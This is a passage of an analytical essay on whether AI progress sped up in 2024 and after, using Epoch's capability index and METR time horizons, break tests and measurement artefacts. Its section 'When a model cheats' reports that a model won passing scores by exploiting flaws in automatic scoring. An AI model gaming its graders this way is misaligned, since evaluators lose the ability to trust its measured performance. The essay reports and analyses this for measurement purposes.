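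The more serious problem is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably because the rule uses only the slope ratio, without accounting for its uncertainty. Soon after a possible bend, the new slope is estimated from only a few models and can easily be twice the old one by chance. Some of the fast detections may also have been due to chance.

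The researchers report no detection rates, so it isn't clear how often the method misses a real acceleration. A true doubling is exactly at the threshold, so noise would decide whether the estimated ratio fell above or below it. Even if the method never missed an acceleration, with a 38% false alarm rate a detection would raise the probability of one from 5% to only 12%. In real data, the researchers found a break in 2024 with a ratio just under 2.

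In a public summary, Ho and colleagues say their method reliably detects a twofold speedup within two to three months. They don't mention the false alarms, though they do say that real accelerations may be more gradual than the sharp bend they simulated. They are more cautious in the full paper, where they call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They also suggest that sequential testing could make it more reliable.

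### How people judge a change

Many forecasters use no formal procedure and simply judge whether recent results look different. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people do this. They describe how Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips in the late 1980s because Japanese manufacturers seemed to be adopting it, but the industry didn't make the switch. They also describe how the bicycle maker Schwinn missed a real change when it dismissed the mountain bike as a fad.

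In their experiments, a computer drew balls from a virtual urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The researchers varied how precise the evidence was, from a 60/40 split of colours in each urn to a 90/10 split. They also varied how stable the system was, from a 2% to a 20% chance of switching before each draw. They told participants the split and the chance of switching, so participants had all the information they needed to calculate the correct answer.

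Massey and Wu expected people to pay too much attention to the balls drawn and too little to the system that produced them, a tendency they called system neglect. People who react in much the same way to every system will overreact when the evidence is weak and changes are rare, and underreact when the evidence is strong and changes are common.

In the first study, 40 participants saw 18 rounds of ten balls and stated the probability of a switch after each ball. When a blue ball appeared in the most stable and noisy condition, they typically raised their estimate by 2 percentage points, when the correct increase was typically 6. In the most unstable and precise condition, they typically raised it by 12 points, when the correct increase was typically 23. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, so this study supports only the relative claim that underreaction was worst where the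 evidence was strongest and changes were most common.

The second study, with 32 students, compared conditions using sequences for which the correct probability of a change was the same. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones, from 60/40 urns with a 5% chance of switching, imply a 41% probability that the switch has happened. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red from 80/20 urns with a 15% chance of switching implies the same probability, although the first sequence looks much more like a change. On average, participants overestimated the probability in stable, noisy conditions and underestimated it in unstable, precise ones.

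In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They should have predicted blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. When they first predicted blue, the true probability of a switch averaged 11% in the most stable and noisy condition and 90% in the most unstable and precise one. Across all conditions, they changed their predictions 42% more often than someone calculating the probabilities perfectly would have.

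In the random-walk example, a rise from 15 to 20 points a year gives 0.087 units of information per model, close to the 0.081 from a ball drawn from the 60/40 urn. If the rate changes about once in ten years, the chance of a change is just under 2% per model. This suggests that a forecaster watching for a modest speedup would be close to the condition in which the students were quickest to see a change that hadn't happened. Overreaction is less of a danger with a doubling, which gives 0.78 units, between the 75/25 and 90/10 urns. The comparison is only rough, because the students knew how often the urn switched, while AI forecasters have to guess how often trends break.

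Practice helps somewhat. In the first study, participants learned after each round whether and when the urn had switched, and system neglect decreased after the first few rounds but didn't disappear. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that average performance improved with experience, but by a lot in some of the 12 conditions and hardly at all in others. Learning depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Forecasters of AI progress get far less feedback than these participants, because breaks are rare and experts may disagree for years about whether one happened.

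## Could the measurement have changed instead of the capability?

A break test can show that a series of measurements changed, but the change may come from how people took the measurements. If a weather station replaces its thermometer, the recorded temperature can jump even if the weather stays the same. Researchers who measure AI often add harder tests, correct their software and rescore old models, sometimes in the same months that developers release new kinds of model. Any of these measurement changes can create a break, hide one or move its date.

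### Units that bend a straight line

The ECI has risen in fairly straight lines, while the time horizon in hours curves sharply upward. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two charts show essentially the same trend in different units. A model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it solves. If new models solve another 6% every four months, the share of tasks solved rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially.

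Treating the length of a time horizon as an amount of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the increase between them was larger than all previous AI progress, while on a log scale it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis doesn't think the log scale is right either. He thinks existing measures can rank models but can't reliably compare the gaps between them.

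A change in measurement is less of a problem for a sharp break than for a gradual one. A smooth change of units, such as taking logarithms, can't create or remove a sharp bend. But it can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration, and in a dozen noisy results, gradual acceleration may look like a sharp bend. Steady progress can produce a truly sharp bend only where the scale switches from one kind of test to another.

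The ECI's units also depend on the S-shaped curve that links capability to scores. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and the fit was about as good (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). Lewis expects such a replacement to alter small gaps between models but not the broad trend. He worries more about the assumption that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. If harder benchmarks had differently shaped curves, the index could show steady progress while capability was speeding up, or the reverse.

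### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier dispute was about sudden jumps in ability as models got larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had, such as multi-digit arithmetic. They called them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models' answers.

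Suppose a test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right, and the model's chance of getting each digit right is p. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% |

As the first column rises in equal steps, the second stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with partial credit for nearly correct ones, the jump became a smooth rise. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

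Wei replied that users often need an exact answer, so a jump in exact answers can matter even if the underlying quantity changes more smoothly. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So scoring explained many of the jumps, but probably not all. The practical lesson was to forecast a smoother underlying quantity and then convert it into scores. The ECI similarly estimates an underlying capability, which can rise without a jump while a benchmark score goes from near 0% to near 100%.

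*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises the common habit of plotting raw scores over time and then looking for speed-ups and inflection points.

### Too few long tasks

An ordinary benchmark has a maximum score, so it stops showing progress as models get close to it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can't go much above 93%, as Lee explains. A break test on MMLU would therefore find a slowdown, however fast the models were improving.

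The time horizon has no maximum value, but it becomes unreliable when models solve most of the long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called this suite "nearly saturated" three months before METR warned about values above 16 hours.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) points out that most of the suite provides almost no information about a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. On METR's curve, the information a task gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. At 98%, those 82 tasks together give only about as much information as six tasks on which the model has an even chance. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single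 task could move the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

A METR researcher who replied to the post agreed that Opus 4.6's horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately. But he said the differences between models were generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together.

Short tasks can also distort the result. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length. Removing the failures at the short end makes the curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

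Another weakness is that METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. One of the time horizon paper's main authors, explaining its limits for METR, relays a colleague's warning that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, while the times for short tasks are right, the measured horizon gains an extra doubling as models progress from short tasks to long ones. If this happened in a year with two real doublings, the chart would show three.

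Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work for it. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but according to the METR researcher, models had already partly saturated it during development. Even when longer tasks are ready, adding them to the suite creates another point where the measurement itself changes.

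### Revisions to past results

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and moved its tests to different software. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that already had them. The new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but the recent trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of ten times a year, up from 3.3 times.

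Most of that difference comes from comparing different periods. The 3.3 is the average since 2019, and METR's original paper had already suggested a doubling every three to five months since 2024, which means growth of 5 to 16 times a year. The estimated doubling time over the whole record only fell from 207 days to about 196. Still, a forecaster who saw the headline figures could easily have concluded that AI progress had sped up in January 2026, when in fact METR had changed its tasks.

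In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that pulls fitted values towards zero. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction probably explains why Becker gave 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 while METR's chart showed 12 hours.

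A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applied in full to the newest model and not at all to one from two years earlier, the six doublings between them would become 5.7, and the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 4.2. That is far too little to remove a twofold change in slope. But the effect is largest at the end of the series, where a forecaster watching for a new break has the fewest results.

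Epoch AI's refits change ECI scores too. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 instead of 150, but only because it used different units. A forecaster should take all the scores from one edition, since scores from different editions may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

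### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Each estimate used a different way of counting attempts in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

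An example with invented numbers shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model honestly solves 35% of its 16-hour tasks, cheats on 25% and fails 40%, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 35% and the time horizon is about 7 hours. If researchers discard the cheating attempts, the success rate is 47% and the horizon is 13 hours. If cheating counts as success, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is 28 hours.

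For GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest and highest estimates differ by more than 4.5 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. If earlier models rarely cheated, the rule for scoring cheating would have affected their estimates much less. A lenient rule would then raise only the latest part of the trend, which would look like an acceleration. A strict rule can hide real progress if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

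### Which models enter the series

In a frontier series, more frequent releases raise the expected record even if the average model is no better. Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points a year and individual models scatter around the trend with Gumbel noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Going from 6 releases a year to 24 eventually raises the expected record by about 1.4 points, or five weeks of progress. This is a level shift, so it can't explain a lasting change in slope unless the number of releases keeps growing. A series that includes every model avoids this problem, but its slope falls if developers start to release more small, cheap models.

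Release dates can also distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose a developer finishes two models six months apart and the second is 7 points better, as the trend predicts. If the developer holds back the first for four months and releases the second immediately, the public sees a gain of 7 points in two months, three times the real rate.

Evaluators also influence which models appear in the data. METR warns on its results page that it may skip some releases or measure them late. The 19 models it left out of the January 2026 update included some that were no longer publicly available and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, that needed major software changes to run.

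### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training on problems like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* observes that frontier progress in 2025 was between time horizons of one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. If those 14 tasks alone determined a model's horizon, and we use the curve from the cheating example, solving nine of them instead of seven would more than double the horizon. The effect is smaller in METR's actual fit, which also includes the other tasks.

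It is hard to say how much this happens. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, written by someone who made one of METR's tasks, says that AI companies explicitly try to score higher on the time horizon chart and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress. This is an informed opinion, but it isn't based on data about how the companies train.

The main author quoted earlier says that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, so test scores will tend to overstate performance on real work unless METR builds more realistic tasks than the companies use in training.

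Such training can improve real skills as well as scores, just as a programmer who practises on exam questions may become a better programmer. But the gain may be narrow. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks. If developers concentrate on software, the software trend could speed up while other abilities improve at the old rate.

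### Do the ECI and the time horizon share a flaw?

The ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but Lewis suggests that the measurement may have changed in both at that point. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that AI sped up than it seems. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, and benchmark makers began to publish many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without Epoch's penalty on large slopes. The newer tests may therefore magnify differences in the skills at which reasoning models excel.

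METR's suite has a similar join between two kinds of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single, short software actions, and the rest mostly require many steps. If a long task consists of ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on each step would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, which happened around 2024. The dispute over emergent abilities involves the same mechanism, with model size on the axis instead of time.

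Lewis finds some support in Epoch's cross-checks. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, showed no acceleration, and a set of mathematics benchmarks appeared to accelerate less than the full index. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, so it may have accounted for the steeper tests correctly and reported a real acceleration. Older benchmarks may also seem less steep only because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the ceiling.

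One reader proposed refitting the ECI with other curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before it. Lewis replied that he expected the acceleration to survive both checks, perhaps slightly weakened. He would not regard that as proof, but he would take the acceleration's disappearance as strong evidence of an artefact. He also conceded that the most important abilities may depend more on reasoning as models improve, in which case newer benchmarks are right to emphasise reasoning.

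Even if Lewis is wrong about the cause, the two measures are not independent evidence of a break, because they test many of the same models on similar kinds of task. Suppose each measure alone gives a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of a break, and the prior probability is 20%. If they were independent, the combined factor would be 9 and the probability of a break would be 69%. If the second only repeats the first, the probability is 43%, the same as with one measure alone. The actual figure is probably between the two. Lewis's argument also applies only to 2024, since it would take another seam to explain a later break.

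### Does one number still describe a model?

An index such as the ECI works best if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether this has changed, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that component accounts for nearly all the variation, a single number is enough to summarize a model's scores.

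On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specialising instead of following a shared recipe of larger models and more data. If he is right, the choice of benchmarks affects an index more than it used to, and adding coding tests would favour companies that specialise in code.

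The evidence is thin, with only seven models in each period. Ceilings may also contribute to the lower correlation. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores that crowd together near 100% correlate less even if models haven't specialised.

Krakauer also ran a CUSUM test on the share of variance explained by the first component, adding models one at a time on four benchmarks. The test placed a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004). But he warns that successive values are not a standard time series, since each set of models contains all the previous ones. His significance test shuffles the order, so it can't distinguish a gradual trend from a structural change. The share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

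For models released since September 2024, he saw signs of a second component that separated reasoning from recall. But he had complete data for only four of these models, too few to test this, and none of the seven analyses he could test confirmed a second component. Other researchers have found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a project that rates tasks by the abilities they require, these results differ partly because the models under study keep changing.

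### Separating an artefact from a real change

The simplest check is to fit the trend again on a fixed set of tasks that every model in the series attempted. If the break disappears, adding new tasks probably caused it. If it remains, the forecaster still has to check whether it comes from a difference between kinds of task within the set, for example by fitting the short and long tasks separately. Scores on a fixed set eventually reach a ceiling, so researchers need a period in which they run both the old and the new tasks on the same models.

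Rerunning old models shows how much of a change comes from new software or scoring. If a 2024 model scores higher under the 2026 procedure than it did originally, that part of the rise comes from the procedure rather than from progress. METR ran a related check by replacing its own software for letting models use tools with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that the choice of software hid or created a jump at that point. Old models can only be rerun while they remain available, which is a good reason for developers to preserve them.

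Held-out tasks, which researchers keep secret, help detect training for the test. If scores accelerate on public tasks but not on secret ones of the same kind and difficulty, the public tasks have probably leaked into training or shaped it. The comparison needs enough public and secret tasks, because with 14 of each, a gap of two or three solved tasks could easily be chance.

The most informative check is a measure with different weaknesses. A third index of automatically graded benchmarks would add little, since it could share the seam that Lewis describes. Experiments that time people working with and without AI depend far less on which tests are popular. In METR's studies of software developers, the effect of AI went from about a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup as time horizons grew from roughly one hour to five, although Lewis notes that the later figure has many caveats. Revenue is also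 independent of benchmark design, but it has its own problem of scale. One of Lewis's readers calculated that, on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

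## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. The evidence built up over about a year, and it is stronger for a speedup than for any particular date or cause.

### The first signs

Kwa and colleagues at METR wrote in March 2025 that the trend in AI time horizons "may have accelerated since 2024". The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, the doubling time was about 70 days. They suspected this figure was too short because the estimates of how long humans take on the easiest problems were probably too low, which would make older models look weaker than they were.

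They had little confidence in the faster rate because it rested on seven frontier models. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was also above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but one high result could have been an outlier. If the long-run trend continued, AI would handle tasks that take a person a month by about mid-2029, but at the faster rate it could do so in 2027 or even late 2026.

### A bend in April 2024

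By December 2025, Epoch AI had enough scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to search for a breakpoint. From 149 models released since December 2021, it kept the 17 that had set a record score and fitted two lines that met at the breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest squared error.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
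| Slope after (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line (lower is better). Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise a 20% prior probability of a break to 59%. But its calculation counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. If the date counts as three parameters, to allow for the search over possible dates, the bent line's BIC rises to 52.7, which is worse than the single line's. The ECI data available in December 2025 were therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a break.

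The old trend was also hard to estimate. Only six of the 17 records came before the bend, and they fit a straight line poorly. The record rose by almost 15 points in just over three months, up to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, then by another 7 in the year to GPT-4 and by less than one point in the year after that. Epoch relaxed its data requirements to include the models from before 2023 and warns that their scores are very uncertain. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122.

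When Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to real models, they found a break in the same month. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale, a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. Their result adds little independent evidence because they used Epoch's benchmark data and the same kind of index.

### METR's revised doubling times

When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for several periods under both the old and the new tasks:

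| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made the recent trend steeper. They lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the trend also sped up on the old tasks, where the slope since 2024 was 1.8 times the average since 2019, compared with 2.2 times on the new ones.

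These ratios somewhat understate the change because the average since 2019 includes the recent period of faster progress. But METR gives no confidence interval for the period since 2024, and a forecaster who picks the starting year after seeing the chart will tend to find a steeper slope.

### Eight curves and four measures

In 2025, Epoch had not tested whether smooth acceleration would fit the data as well as a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight curves:

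- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with a bend, if BIC favoured one
- a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch fitted these to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

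The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's prediction error over the following six months. They then added one more result and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve with too many parameters tends to do badly on this test because it fits noise that does not recur. They chose the six-month range in advance, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having enough data.

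Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This held when Epoch prepared the data in different ways. In one version, it filled in the days between records by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

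Epoch also checked whether removing a single result, or a block of a tenth of the data, would change which curve ranked first. Several other accelerating curves stayed close to the top-ranked curve, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. Choosing the top-ranked curve also required hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models when no company had released such a model.

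On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasised in recent training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have concentrated on such tasks because automatic checking makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

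### A break before its supposed cause

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch's best estimate of the break and 24 days after the end of the estimate's 90% interval.

METR's data contain the same puzzle, because two analyses of them place the break on opposite sides of the first reasoning model's release. A blogger removed a random fifth of the frontier models, fitted a bent line to the rest, and repeated this a few thousand times. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% came before the middle of May. The samples share most of their data, so this spread understates the uncertainty, typically by about half. Epoch AI also fitted METR's data, and it put the break in October 2024 with an acceleration of 40%.

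A data error explains very little of the early date, because correcting it moves the best-fitting break by only a few weeks. Epoch's 2025 table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but its later tables list the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7.

The more likely explanation is that the top score barely rose in the year after GPT-4. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) scores 126.5. Top scores then began to rise again, and a trend line with a single bend fits best with the bend near the end of the flat period.

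Models without reasoning also improved during this recovery. Their highest score rose from 126.5 points to 137.6 in the year to February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of about 11 points. In the METR data that Epoch used, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the reasoning model o1-preview, although the error ranges overlap.

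The size of the acceleration therefore depends on what counts as the old rate. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, which is 2.3 times the average rate for non-reasoning models since GPT-4, 1.7 times the rate from December 2021 to April 2024, and 1.3 times the rate for non-reasoning models after the pause. The 2.3 figure overstates the acceleration because it starts the old trend at GPT-4, which was well ahead of other models when it was released. The 1.3 figure understates it because it starts the old trend at the bottom of a dip.

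### Possible causes

The best evidence that reasoning matters comes from comparing models trained from the same base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, a month later. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. The two lines in Epoch AI's analysis imply a similar jump. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

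This is good evidence for a level shift. A lasting change in slope requires something that keeps improving from one model to the next. Reasoning offers two candidates, the amount of reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses to answer each question, because developers can increase both. Epoch AI notes that both increased in the same few months that models began to write out their reasoning, so the data cannot separate their effects.

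Reinforcement learning could also explain why progress picked up before September 2024. Developers may have used it to improve programming skills before they released models that reason at length. Some people suspect this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024, but this is a guess because Anthropic has not described the training methods. An older technique, training on human ratings of answers, came too early to be the cause, since OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, released in January 2022.

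The newer benchmarks may also exaggerate the skills of reasoning models, as Lewis suggested, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact.

The most plausible explanation combines three changes: progress resumed in early 2024 after the pause that followed GPT-4, reasoning models added about five points in September, and the frontier then kept rising faster than its earlier average. A fit with one bend has to merge these changes into a single date. If so, April 2024 is not the date of any particular cause.

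If increases in reinforcement learning are keeping the slope high, the slope could fall again. A developer can increase reinforcement learning many times over at little cost while it is a small part of the training budget, but not once it makes up most of the budget.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the fast growth may be temporary. They treat the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

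horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base model's ability and its reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, slows after its inflection point, and levels off. Multiplying S-curves adds their growth rates, and a curve stops adding to growth once it levels off. A new technology can therefore keep overall growth fast if it arrives as growth from an old one slows. Without another breakthrough, growth ends when the last curve levels off.

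In the model fitted to METR's data, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing.

The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But these errors are calculated in minutes, so the few most recent models determine the result. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188 to the total squared error, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's two seconds adds 0.09. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, where an error of the same proportion counts equally for both models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

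Later results contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its error range included 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the bottom of its error range was five hours.

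The two-part model did better, but its forecasts were also too low. They stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when an exponential fitted to the same 15 AI models gives a horizon of just under five hours. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had already reached 5.9 hours.

The long-run exponential therefore failed for the same reason as the plateau. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old rate implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly reached at least 16 hours by May. The researcher's month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

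These failures do not rule out a plateau at a higher level, because it is hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. Ge and colleagues claim only that a plateau is plausible, and they recommend judging the competing forecasts against later data. METR's tasks no longer help much with this comparison because they are too short for the newest models.

### Did the faster slope predict later models?

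The strongest check on a claimed break is whether the new slope predicts the performance of models released after the analysis. The latest record in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The table extends three curves fitted to the same 17 records and compares them with every later record in Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026. The smooth curve is a quadratic, which accelerates steadily and has no break.

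| Model | Release | Actual ECI | Single line | Bent line | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 151.5 | 155.3 | 154.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 |

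The single line's forecasts were too low every time, with a typical error of 4.7 points. The bent line's typical error was 0.8 points. The comparison can't be much more accurate than that, because the forecasts and the results come from different editions of the index, and some scores differ by about a point between editions.

The single line's misses are weaker evidence against it than they look, because the original 17 records scatter around it by about 4 points. Four of the five new models also come from OpenAI, so their errors are probably related. But the new results change the conclusion about the break. With all 22 records, the BIC is about 63 for the single line and 53 for the bent one. The bent line now has the lower BIC even with the heavier penalty for the break date, which raises it to 59.

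No model set a record in the 84 days between 9 June and 1 September, which left the frontier about 4 points below the bent line. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the frontier caught up after an earlier, longer gap of 104 days between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

The smooth curve predicted the later models as well as the bent line did. The 2026 results are therefore evidence that progress sped up, but not that it did so in a sharp break. The difference matters for longer forecasts because the bent line continues at about 15 points a year, while the smooth curve keeps getting steeper. Their forecasts differ by only 2 points at the start of 2027, which one unusually good or bad model could hide, but by 15 points at the start of 2029.

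## Did it speed up again after late 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, but the best evidence comes from inside the company and most of it is secret. Public scores showed no second acceleration across the industry by June 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic's gains came from a single step, a steady faster rate, or a rate that is still rising.

### One model far above the line

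In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 points above the trend on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and public ECI scores are not directly comparable.

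Anthropic measures acceleration with a slope ratio, using a breakpoint that it chooses. When the surprise is at the very end of the series, the ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint, because an earlier breakpoint spreads the same surprise over more time. A simplified version shows how much. If the series was on the old line at the breakpoint and then rose steadily to the latest model, the ratio is:

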